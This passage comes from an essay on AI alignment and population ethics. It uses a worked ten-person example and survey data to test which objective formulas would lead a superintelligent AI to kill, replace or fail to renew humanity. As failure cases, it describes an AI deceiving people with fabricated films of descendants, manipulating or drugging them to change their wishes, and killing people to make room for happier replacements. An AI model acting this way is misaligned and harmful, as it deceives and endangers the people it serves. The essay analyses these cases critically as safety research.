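| Leave all ten at 55 | 550 | 74 | 23 |
| 10% chance of 1,000 each, otherwise all die | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| Kill nine for certain, one has 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 32 |

If the AI takes the square root of each person's wellbeing before adding, it leaves the ten people alone. If it adds their wellbeing first and then takes the square root, it rejects the gamble but kills nine people for certain, because a guaranteed total of 1,000 carries no risk. A developer who made an AI cautious about its overall score could therefore make it more willing to kill.

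The minimum level of wellbeing considered earlier also becomes ambiguous when outcomes are uncertain. If it applies to each person's expected wellbeing, the risky treatment meets a minimum of 35, because each person expects 100 units. Killing nine people chosen by a fair lottery also meets it. If the minimum applies to what actually happens to each person, the AI cannot do anything that has even a tiny chance of killing someone.

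A direct cap on the chance of death falls between these extremes. Suppose the AI may not launch until the risk falls from 50% to 1%. The wait would be under six years if the risk halved every year, but about 76 years if it fell by 5% a year. In the slower case, about 85% of the people alive now would die before the launch, and average life expectancy for everyone alive now would be about 240 years, compared with 774 under the nine-year delay. That is a very large loss by a person-affecting standard, although 240 years is still six times their life expectancy without superintelligence.

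The cap would have to apply only to deaths the AI causes, because no plan could satisfy a cap on all deaths while people were still dying of old age. The developer would therefore have to distinguish causing a death from failing to prevent one. The cap must also cover all the AI's decisions together, because a hundred separate launches, each with a 1% chance of killing everyone, would together have a 63% chance of doing so. And it must protect everyone alive at the time of the launch, because after a 76-year wait most of them would not be on a list made at the start.

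## Would the wishes of living people secure the next generation?

An AI that counts only living people might still provide for a next generation, because most living people want one. Many want children, and many want humanity to continue after them. The argument is that if the AI serves these people well, it will help them have children and leave those children a decent world.

In the ten-person example, each living person has 40 units in Renewal and 55 in Last generation. The 40 already includes the pleasure of raising children, so someone who gives this reply has to say that 40 is too low. Suppose having human descendants is worth a further d units to each person. Renewal then gives the ten people 400 + 10d and beats Last generation if d is above 15. It also beats Succession without killing if d is above 5, as long as artificial successors provide nothing that people want from descendants.

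Because the AI adds up wellbeing, a strong wish held by a few people can count for more than a weak wish held by everyone. If three people valued descendants at 60 units each and the other seven did not care, the total of 180 would outweigh the loss of 150. If all ten valued descendants at 12 units each, the total would be only 120, and the AI would let humanity end even though everyone wanted it to continue.

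### How much living people depend on later ones

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) gives a reason to think that descendants are worth a great deal to living people. The title refers to the survival of other people after one's own death. Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks few would be indifferent, and much of what they do would come to seem less worthwhile. Cancer researchers, for instance, might lose heart because a cure may be a long way off and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. People who work to reform an institution or carry on a tradition would have similar reasons to give up.

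The asteroid would also kill people's friends and families, which could explain much of the reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years but everyone alive can still live a normal lifespan. This is close to Last generation. In the novel, people lose interest even in pleasures that have nothing to do with the future, and the government opens pornography shops to keep them interested in sex. Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would suffer from "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair". If so, the figure of 55 for Last generation is much too high, and an AI that cared only about the ten people would have a strong reason to give them successors.

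Scheffler admits that this is speculation. Some philosophers reply that the last people could find enough worthwhile projects among themselves, even if they had good reason to regret that nobody would follow them. A capable AI would also weaken some of Scheffler's examples. It might cure cancer within the last generation's lifetime, and in Parfit's thousand-year case people would have centuries to finish what they started. But longer lives might not prevent the demoralisation Scheffler describes. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the published lectures, points out that such demoralisation makes sense however people feel about their own deaths.

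Scheffler also uses the asteroid to argue that people care about more than their own experiences. The news would distress them only because they already cared whether the Earth was destroyed. An AI that relieved their distress but left the asteroid on course would not give them what they wanted.

### Satisfying the wish without the children

Whether an AI would relieve the distress or provide the children depends on what its developer means by wellbeing. On a hedonic account, wellbeing is pleasant feelings, so the wish for descendants counts only through the feelings it produces. On a preference account, wellbeing is getting what one wants, even if one never finds out.

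The table shows the wellbeing of each of the ten people if d is 20 and each child lowers every living person's wellbeing by 1.5 units. Ten children therefore lower it by 15 units, as in the example.

| What the AI does | Hedonic account | Preference account |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the ten to raise ten children | 60 | 60 |
| Helps them to raise only two children, which satisfies them | 72 | 72 |
| Creates 90 artificial beings whom they accept as descendants | 65 | 65 |
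| Raises nobody, but convinces them that children are growing up elsewhere | 75 | 55 |
| Raises nobody, and replaces their wish with an equally strong one that is already satisfied | 75 | 75 |

On the hedonic account, the AI does best by lying to people about the next generation. It could show them convincing films of a thriving colony and tell them they are too old to visit. The deception would get easier as people died, because fewer would be left to find out, and once they had all died, nobody could be disappointed.

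On the preference account, the lie would not satisfy people's preferences, because they want actual children. But the AI could change what they want. If it persuaded or drugged the ten into wanting Shulman and Bostrom's fourteen stars as strongly as they had wanted descendants, each would have 75 units without any children.

Counting frustrated wishes as losses, instead of counting satisfied ones as gains, does not help. Each person would have 40 units in Renewal and 35 in Last generation, where the unmet wish would subtract 20. If those were the only options, the AI would provide children. But if it could remove the wish, each person would have 55 units in Last generation, because there would be no unmet wish to subtract.

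A developer could tell the AI to count only the wishes that people had when it started. That would remove the AI's incentive to change people's wishes, but the AI would also ignore people who later changed their minds for good reasons. For example, it would keep encouraging a couple to have a child after they had decided against it.

The table's second row assumes that people want humanity to continue but don't much mind how many people there are. But Scheffler observes that people often want their own family, nation or tradition to survive, and that some care about the group's survival almost as much as the survival of the people they love. An AI could not satisfy these wishes with a few children on a reserve, because it would need enough people to keep many languages, religions and ways of life going. Someone who wants a child of their own also cannot be satisfied with somebody else's.

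People may be equally particular about artificial successors. Many who oppose them prefer their own kind, much as parents prefer their own child to a kinder and cleverer stranger. They do not claim that human happiness is worth more than artificial happiness. They would not let anyone sterilise their relatives to make room for better people, and they feel the same about the species. Some would accept very gradual change, as in evolution, if each generation approved of the next and nobody was displaced.

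This is a better defence against replacement than any claim about how much wellbeing humans produce, because making the artificial beings happier does not weaken it. But it protects human children only as long as people keep that preference. Critics reply that people do not endorse all their inherited preferences, and that they might come to love artificial beings as much as they love children. In the example, Succession without killing would score higher than Renewal if the artificial beings satisfied just over three quarters of a wish worth 20 units, so they would not have to be perfect substitutes. An AI that designed its successors could also design them to be lovable.

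### Children who outlive the people who wanted them

Suppose the AI raises ten human children because their parents want them. Under a fixed list that excludes the children, their wellbeing counts only for its effect on their parents. If a wish stops counting when the person who has it dies, the AI has no further reason to look after the children once the last parent is dead. It would also have no reason to save anything for the children's old age, unless their parents worried about it.

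The developer could let wishes count after death. This fits Scheffler's view that events after our deaths can matter to us, and it is how people treat wills. The AI would then keep protecting later generations for as long as the ten had wanted it to. But it would also side with the dead whenever the generations disagreed. If the ten had wanted grandchildren and their children did not want to have any, the AI would count only the wishes of the ten.

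With an updating list, each generation would protect the next. This might work for a long time, but it could fail whenever one generation lost interest in having successors. If each generation had a 95% chance of wanting successors enough to make sacrifices for them, the chance that 20 generations in a row would do so is only about 36%. Strong wishes today therefore give later people less security than they seem to.

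The quality of later lives depends on living people's concern in the same way. In the depletion example, an AI would conserve resources for the children if parents gave their children's wellbeing more than a thirtieth of the weight they gave their own. Most parents care about their children far more than that, so their wishes would stop the AI from ruining the world for the next generation. But if people's concern halved with each generation, their children would get half the weight they gave themselves, their grandchildren a quarter, and the fifth generation one thirty-second. That is below the threshold, so the AI would accept a depletion that harmed only the fifth generation if the gains and losses were the same as in the example.

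### What surveys show

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two samples of Americans (185 and 251 people) and one of Chinese participants (143 people). In each sample, 66% to 70% thought extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad, and the rest thought it would be good.

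Most of the Americans asked about their assumptions had imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, so we may learn little from their answers about how they would judge a comfortable end. Still, they tended to think that extinction without suffering would be bad, though less bad. Two of the reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations.

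Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's to distinguish concern about the deaths in a catastrophe from concern about the loss of humanity's future. Some participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone, while others read different versions of the scenario. Those in the first group who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether going from no deaths to 80% was worse than going from 80% to everyone, or the reverse. Participants who chose the second step judged the end of humanity to matter more than the deaths of most people alive.

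| Version | Second step is worse, UK | Second step is worse, US |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It makes people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and humanity would otherwise reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

When a catastrophe kills people, most participants think mainly about the victims. The second version, in which nobody dies, is the closest to Last generation. The share who found the end of humanity especially bad doubled in this version in the British sample, but the smaller rise in the American sample was not statistically significant. In both countries, a large majority ranked universal infertility as the worst of the three outcomes. But the infertility is involuntary, so some participants may have been thinking of people who wanted children and could not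 have them.

These answers show which outcomes people prefer, but an AI would also need to know how much they would give up. In the example, each person loses 15 of their 55 units under Renewal, or 27%. In Coleman and colleagues' survey of Americans, the median respondent would spend 11% of global income on reducing the risk of extinction. The comparison is rough, because income is not wellbeing, and people who think extinction is unlikely might pay more to prevent it if it were certain. But it gives no assurance that people want humanity to continue enough to accept the loss under Renewal.

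How much priority people give to preventing extinction also depends on how researchers ask. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of the Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. An AI that learned from answers to the first question would do far more for humanity's survival than one that learned from answers to the second.

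Surveys have also tested whether people share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of a million people with neutral lives and to rate the addition of one more person from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). On average, they rated adding an extremely happy person 5.1 and adding an extremely unhappy person 3.1. Both ratings are about one point from the midpoint of 4, so the participants showed neither neutrality nor the procreation asymmetry.

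A second study of 369 people found the same symmetry whether the world was empty or already held ten billion people, although adding someone to an empty world made a bigger difference. Caviola and colleagues also describe earlier work by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 15% of participants thought a future child's suffering, but not the child's happiness, was morally relevant to a couple's decision.

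A commenter in *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the research, doubted that participants were judging the new life by itself. The commenter argued that people find it very hard to set aside the effects on parents and society, so they may call a happy child good because the child makes other people happy. This worry is reasonable, but it applies less to the empty world, where nobody else could benefit.

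If the results are right, many people want good lives to exist for their own sake, and an AI that satisfied their preferences would have some reason to create them. But this wish had limits in another study, where participants chose between happy, well-resourced civilisations that differed only in size. They preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, and their median ideal size was 1.5 million. An AI that aimed for that median would keep humanity going, but with less than a thousandth of its present population.

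### Objectives learned from people

Developers usually train an AI system on human choices rather than writing its objective as a formula, and this already affects whose interests count. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the main methods in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare possible outputs, and the system learns a score that predicts which ones they will prefer. In an assistance game, a machine works with a person, and its goal is whatever that person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to infer it from what they do, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

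People who do not exist yet cannot make choices or compare outputs, so Eckersley thinks assistance games may build in a person-affecting view. This could produce what economists call a dictatorship of the present, in which nothing that happens to later generations can change how the AI ranks its options. The AI would still consider later generations if living people cared about them, so an assistance game is a practical version of the reply that living people's wishes will protect their descendants.

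The AI would have to infer how strong those wishes are. The most common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

exp(β × U(c)),

where U(c) is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. Suppose β is 0.1 and everyone knows that having a child would cost them 15 units. If 70% of people have a child, the model implies that a child is worth about 23.5 units to a typical person. If only 30% do, it implies a value of about 6.5, and an AI that fitted one set of preferences to everybody would conclude that people are better off childless.

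Birth rates have fallen in much of the world, so this could happen in practice. The decline may reflect weak concern for posterity, as some people think, but people may also have fewer children because housing is expensive or they have not found a partner. In the last two cases, the model would wrongly infer that they do not want children. Observing more behaviour would not necessarily correct the mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's result that even a preference for simpler explanations cannot always separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it.

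Asking people directly has different problems. Caviola and colleagues found that participants favoured both higher total and higher average wellbeing. They even preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised its average. An AI trained on such comparisons might learn the same preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant, instead of targeting preferences. Everyone affected would negotiate those standards. This would avoid some of the problems of guessing what people want. But future people cannot take part in a negotiation, so they would depend on someone choosing to represent them.

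In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, proposed a more ambitious solution called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. People who knew more would not be fooled by films of an imaginary colony, so the proposal deals with deception. It also lets future generations count for their own sake, if that is what people would want on reflection.

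The extrapolation still starts from people who exist, but nobody knows where it would lead. Some critics fear that people would conclude on reflection that it is wrong to have a child without enhancing it, which would leave parents who disagreed with little choice. Reflection may also make people more sympathetic to the total view. Participants' preference for the population with the better total grew stronger when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect. A short survey prompt is very different from Yudkowsky's idealised reflection, but if deeper reflection had the same effect, people's extrapolated wishes could favour artificial successors.

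### How language models answer moral questions

Researchers can also test which moral views a trained model expresses. Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave 15 language models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure utilitarian attitudes. It measures impartial beneficence, the view that people should do the most good for everyone even if it requires personal sacrifice, and instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7, and Marraffini and colleagues averaged each model's answers over several wordings because wording affects models' answers.

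| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Most of the models rejected instrumental harm more firmly than the public did. Smaller models, such as Gemma, tended to endorse impartial beneficence very strongly, while the larger ones gave answers closer to the public's. All 15 models are several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

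The questionnaire also has no questions about creating or replacing people. A model's rejection of instrumental harm would probably count against Killing and replacement, which sacrifices ten people for a larger total. But Succession without killing and Last generation harm nobody in the questionnaire's sense. Strong impartial beneficence might count in favour of artificial successors, if the model includes them among those who should benefit.

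## Which objectives would protect living people and still allow new ones?

A developer could combine the two kinds of objective by counting living people's wellbeing in full and multiplying everyone else's by a weight between 0 and 1. If the same weight applies to all new beings, the AI never chooses Renewal in the ten-person example. As the weight rises, the AI switches from Last generation to Succession without killing, and then to killing the ten.

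If the weight applies only to new humans, the AI chooses Renewal when w is between about 0.19 and a third. Above a third, it would kill the ten and raise 20 engineered humans with 100 units each, if it could. If it could raise 30, it wouldn't choose Renewal at any weight.

The four outcomes leave out an obvious compromise, in which humans and artificial beings both have a future. Suppose that in a fifth outcome, Sharing, the AI gives each of the ten people 38 units, helps them raise ten children with 75 units each, and uses the remaining resources for 75 artificial beings with 100 units each. If all new beings have the same weight w, Sharing scores 380 + 8,250w, which is always lower than the score for Succession without killing.

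Giving human children and artificial beings separate weights works better. If human children count in full and artificial beings count at a tenth, Sharing scores 1,880, ahead of Succession without killing (1,350), Renewal (1,200), Killing and replacement (1,000) and Last generation (550). But replacing the ten with 20 engineered humans would score 2,000. Even if the AI could not do that, it would kill the ten once each artificial being had more than about 452 units. To prevent this, the discount would have to grow as fast as the AI's ability to design happier beings.

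### Priority for humans as a group

Hong's group prioritarianism avoids this race by making each extra unit of a group's wellbeing count for less as the group gets better off. The value of an outcome is

g(W_H) + g(W_A),

where W_H is the total wellbeing of humans, W_A is the total wellbeing of artificial beings, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as a square root. When artificial beings already have a great deal of wellbeing, adding more can do less good than keeping a human alive. This is how Hong rejects Beneficent Replacement, the principle that swapping a human for ten much happier artificial beings is always an improvement.

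The choice of g determines the human share of resources. The table shows the share that maximises the formula if each group's wellbeing is proportional to its resources.

| Function g | Artificial beings 1,000 times as efficient | 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fourth root | 9% | 4% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |

In the ten-person example, the square root ranks Sharing first, at about 120, followed by Succession without killing at 116 and Killing and replacement at 100. If the artificial beings were ten times as happy, Succession without killing would overtake Sharing. With a logarithm, Sharing would stay ahead however happy they were. But the logarithm would make Renewal infinitely bad, because Renewal contains no artificial beings and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

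Hong avoids this by treating populations that contain different groups as incomparable. Creating a new group is then never an improvement, just as, on a strong person-affecting view, creating a new person never is. The drawback is that an AI could not rank Renewal against Sharing. Hong also accepts that forming a new group by oppressing some of its members would not make the world worse.

The formula protects humans as a group, but not the individuals now alive. For simplicity, Hong adds up wellbeing within each group, so the AI would act on the total view among humans. Like an AI that maximised total human wellbeing, it would kill the ten to raise 20 engineered humans.

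The result also depends heavily on how the developer draws the groups. If every individual is a separate group, the formula becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it leads to the same replacement as the total view. Hong suggests that a group matters morally when membership helps to explain large differences in wellbeing. This would separate humans from artificial beings, but it could also separate artificial beings from one another. With a logarithm, humans get half the resources if artificial beings form one group, but only 1% if they form 99. Hong thinks people could not really turn each new set of beings into a separate group, because they would have to treat every set completely differently. An AI that designed minds might find this easier, because some digital minds could differ more from each other than a human does from a cat, as Shulman and Bostrom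 point out.

### A reserved share

Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar division without a formula. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to super-beneficiaries. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as giving everything to humans, because digital minds could make the world so much richer that a tiny share would exceed everything people have today.

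They see the split as a hedge against being wrong about ethics, and as a bargain that people with different values could accept. The split works only if the extra wealth exists. In the ten-person example, the AI needs 10% of its resources to keep the ten alive at 45 units each, so they would starve on a share of 0.01%.

A total maximiser would not keep to the bargain voluntarily, since even 0.01% is a loss. The developer would have to fix the share in advance, and somebody would have to maintain it after digital minds outnumbered humans. Ordinary democratic rules would not protect the share, because the digital majority could vote to change property rights. An equal right to welfare payments would not protect it either, because if a universal basic income went wherever it did the most good, it could pay for a year of a digital mind's life instead of a day of a human's.

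Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and want to design their successors to do the same. This raises the question of whether engineering someone's consent is acceptable. They note that many people would object to genetically engineering children to have particular loyalties, even though parents routinely try to pass on their values.

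### Weighting people by their connections

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a different kind of weight. An agent adds up everyone's wellbeing after multiplying it by how closely each individual is connected to the agent:

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of individual i, and c(i) is the share of the agent's "pattern" that i carries. The pattern includes memories, values, relationships and shared history. An egoist sets c at 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone. An AI acting for a community would use the community's pattern.

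To calculate c, Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of information equally among everyone who carries it. The only person who holds a memory gets all the credit for it, and a million speakers of a language get a millionth each. The weights therefore add up to a fixed amount, and creating more individuals only divides it into smaller shares. A trillion artificial beings that shared nothing with humans except general knowledge could never together weigh more than that knowledge.

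Suppose an AI acts for the ten people, whose successors come only after all ten have died. The children carry on 60% of the community's pattern, and artificial beings carry on 30%. Each generation then contributes its average wellbeing multiplied by its share of the pattern.

| Outcome | The ten living people | Their successors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 40 | 60% of 80 = 48 | 88 |
| Succession without killing | 45 | 30% of 100 = 30 | 75 |
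| Last generation | 55 | none | 55 |
| Killing and replacement | 0 | 30% of 100 = 30 | 30 |

Renewal ranks first, and killing the ten to make room for more artificial beings gains nothing. But Renewal's lead over Succession without killing is fragile. It disappears if the artificial beings carry more than 43% of the pattern, or if they carry only 30% but have more than about 143 units each. An AI could easily teach its successors every diary, recording and family story the ten had left, which is more than most children remember. Hendrycks would welcome AIs that built up a shared history with people in this way, as long as they joined society gradually and did not overwhelm it.

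Hendrycks also gives a derivation to show that adding a vast population of strangers harms the community. If M newcomers join N existing members and share only the generic part of their pattern, G, the score changes by about

M / (N + M) × G × (newcomers' wellbeing − members' wellbeing).

This is negative for the barely happy newcomers Hendrycks has in mind, but positive for super-beneficiaries, the beings most likely to replace humans.

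Adelstein objects in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* that a fixed sum of concern leads to the same problems as the average view. If everyone is miserable, creating more people who are slightly less miserable counts as an improvement, because some of the concern moves to them. Making everyone happier while adding some moderately happy people can count as a loss. Adelstein also denies that similarity matters morally, arguing that if two alien species had equal capacities for pleasure and pain, it would be strange to care more about one because its number of limbs made its psychology more like ours.

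The objection about copies applies most directly to killing. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of 1,000 identical AIs to closing browser tabs, because the pattern survives. Adelstein replies that, by the same reasoning, killing everyone on Earth would not be bad if an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere. An AI could exploit this reasoning by running a copy of each of the ten and then killing the originals. Hendrycks says that simulations should not replace embodied human lives, but the formula allows this if the copies are at least as well off.

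A variant of Eigenism protects individuals more firmly by taking the logarithm of an irreplaceable person's wellbeing. Death reduces that wellbeing to zero, which scores minus infinity, so no gain for others can outweigh it. People the AI could easily restore from a backup don't get this protection, so the AI could weaken someone's protection by backing them up. And if an irreplaceable person will die whatever the AI does, all its plans score minus infinity and it has no way to choose between them.

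### Rules instead of weights

A developer could instead remove some options before the AI compares the rest. If a total maximiser is forbidden to kill anyone, it chooses Succession without killing. The rule protects living people from the most direct threat, but displacement still happens and human births stop.

The rule does not fully protect even living people, because the AI could obey it and still let the ten starve by cutting off their supplies. A guaranteed minimum, such as the floor of 35 units considered earlier, would prevent this. But the ten have 45 each in Succession without killing, so the minimum gives the AI no reason to help them have children.

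A third rule could protect people's freedom to have children. Besides forbidding sterilisation, it would have to require the AI to provide for the children, because a couple without food or medical care is not really free to have them. The guaranteed minimum would also have to cover the children after birth. If the ten want children, only Renewal and Sharing satisfy all three rules. A total maximiser would choose Sharing, at 8,630 units, over Renewal, at 1,200.

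It would still prefer that the ten did not want children, because Succession without killing is worth 820 units more than Sharing. So it would have a reason to discourage parenthood in any way the rules allowed, such as by making childless life more attractive.

Freedom to have children can also conflict with the other protections. If the human population grew by 1% a year, it would double about every 70 years and be roughly 1,000 times as large after 700 years. If that growth continued, no fixed reserve could guarantee everyone a minimum. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would then probably limit births or require parents to set money aside for each child. Shulman and Bostrom use the case to defend limits on how fast digital minds reproduce, but it also suggests that humans' freedom to have children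 cannot be absolute.

None of the three rules limits how much of the world goes to artificial beings. In Sharing, they outnumber humans 75 to 20, and if they also controlled the resources, humans would depend on their goodwill. Preventing displacement requires further protection, such as a share reserved for humans that artificial beings cannot vote away.

### Why duties do not guarantee safety

Rules like these resemble deontology, the family of moral theories on which people have duties not to treat others in certain ways, even when doing so would lead to better results. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an AI could follow a respectable version of deontology and still bring about human extinction, even though deontology usually includes strong duties not to harm, which make it look like a natural choice for a safe AI.

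Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. On this view, because having a child causes someone to experience both pains and pleasures, it is permissible only if the pleasures are much greater. Suppose a child's life will contain 120 units of good and 40 of bad, for a net total of 80. If harms count four times as much as benefits, the child's life scores 120 − 160, or −40, and having the child is wrong. More familiar arguments against having children often require most lives to be bad on balance, but this one does not.

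An AI that accepted this argument might refuse to help with births. But D'Alessandro points out that some deontologists permit an agent to commit a smaller wrong now to prevent itself from committing greater wrongs later. If the AI regards creating each new being as a wrong, and expects people to use it to create 10²³ of them, it might kill or disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people alive today to avoid being used this way.

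Even an AI forbidden to commit any wrong could persuade people to stop having children, or it might acquire resources legitimately and refuse to sell them at prices parents could afford. A ban on killing would permit both methods, and either could lead to Last generation. D'Alessandro thinks extinction caused by a superhumanly persuasive AI would be a tragedy even if people agreed to it, much as a suicide under severe social pressure is.

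Other versions of deontology have different weaknesses. If it is wrong to impose serious harm on people without their consent, having children may be wrong because nobody can consent to being born. Under some non-aggregative theories, the number of deaths doesn't matter, and the choice should be made by a lottery weighted by how many people each option would save. If the options were human extinction and the loss of half the population, such a lottery would result in extinction a third of the time.

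Adding an absolute ban on harm does not solve the problem. An AI forbidden to take any risk of seriously harming anyone could do nothing. A limit on risk would not help it choose between two acts that both exceeded the limit, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other everyone, so the developer would have to add a rule for choosing the lesser harm. D'Alessandro also considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits. Creating the child in the example would then score 40 and be permissible, but the closer the weights are to equal, the closer the theory comes to maximising good results.

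These arguments count against giving an AI a general theory of harm and trusting it to work out the consequences, but a ban on killing or a guaranteed minimum could still be useful. Specific protections for living people and for parents are safer, provided that the developer also says what the AI should do when these protections conflict.

### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) offers a reason against replacement that doesn't depend on a duty not to harm. He defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Someone who gladly destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the first merely as a container for beauty. Similarly, an AI that replaces a person with a happier one treats the person as a container for wellbeing.

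Cohen does not make this bias absolute. Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, formalizes it as a rule that we should replace x with y only if y is better by more than a bonus x gets for being the particular thing it is. In the example, killing the ten produces 550 more units than Succession without killing, so a bonus of more than 55 units for each living person would prevent it. A larger gain from killing would require a larger bonus.

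Bader notes that a bonus for existing would also go to any artificial beings the AI creates. Killing and replacement has 100 surviving individuals, the same number as Succession without killing, so giving each of them the same bonus leaves the difference at 550, and the AI still kills the ten. To avoid this, the developer has to limit the bonus to those who exist before the AI chooses. But if the AI kills the ten anyway and then applies the same rule again, it will protect their replacements. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, objects that a real conservative would want to restore what was lost rather than preserve whatever had taken its place.

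Cohen's bias can cover both persons and the species, but protecting one does not protect the other. A bonus for each of the ten would give the AI no reason to help them have children. A bonus for keeping humanity going, like the one based on Frick's idea, would have to exceed 1,370 units to raise Sharing above Killing and replacement. The AI could also earn that bonus while giving up less, by killing the ten and raising a few children from stored embryos.

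Cohen's own remarks about human beings concern their traits as well as their survival. He would not want genetic engineering to remove every bad human trait, such as envy, partly because those traits belong to the creatures we cherish, and partly because "they are us". Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu (2016), in *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, think the second reason is generally stronger, but that it needs to be distinguished from racial or sexual prejudice. They discuss Thomas Hurka's suggestion that loyalty to a group can be reasonable when its members share a history that has produced something good. That could support some loyalty to humanity, though less than people owe to friends and family.

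Philosophers disagree about whether Cohen's examples support his conclusion. *Conservatism Reconsidered* argues that most of them are compatible with ordinary theories of value. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) explains the bias by the pain of losing things we are attached to. That explanation would give humans little protection from an AI that killed everyone at once, because nobody would be left to feel the loss. Nebel instead limits the bias to things that can themselves be better or worse off, and bases it on concern for their good. This version clearly covers persons, but it covers the species only if things can go well or badly for a species itself.

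Bader doubts that giving existing things extra value can make them irreplaceable, since enough value elsewhere will always outweigh it. Bader finds it more promising to say that they have a status that others must respect. For an AI, this would mean a constraint on how it treats existing people, instead of an objective that gives them extra value.

### How the objectives compare

The table applies the main objectives to the ten-person example, including Sharing and the possibility of engineered humans. The last four rows are for an AI that maximises total wellbeing with added rules.

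| Objective | Are living people safe from killing? | Are humans safe from displacement? | Do human births continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | No | No | No |
| Average wellbeing, counting the dead | Only if replacements are not too efficient | No | No |
| Total human wellbeing | No, if happier humans could replace them | Yes, if "human" excludes uploads | Yes |
| Fixed list | As a group, but not individually | Yes | No |
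| One weight for all new beings | If the weight is below 0.45 | If the weight is below 0.011 | No |
| Group prioritarianism | No | Partly, because humans keep a share | Yes, within that share |
| Eigenism | Yes, unless copies carry their pattern | Only if artificial beings carry much less of the pattern | Only if artificial beings carry much less of the pattern |
| Cohen's bias, for persons | Unless the gain from killing is large enough | No | No |
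| Cohen's bias, for the species | No | Perhaps only a small population | Yes, but perhaps very few |
| Ban on killing | Yes, but the AI may let them starve | No | No |
| Ban and guaranteed minimum | Yes | No | No |
| Ban, minimum, and freedom and means to have children | Yes | No | If people want children |
| All three rules and a reserved share | Yes | Partly, if the share is large enough and lasts | If people want children and the share can support them |
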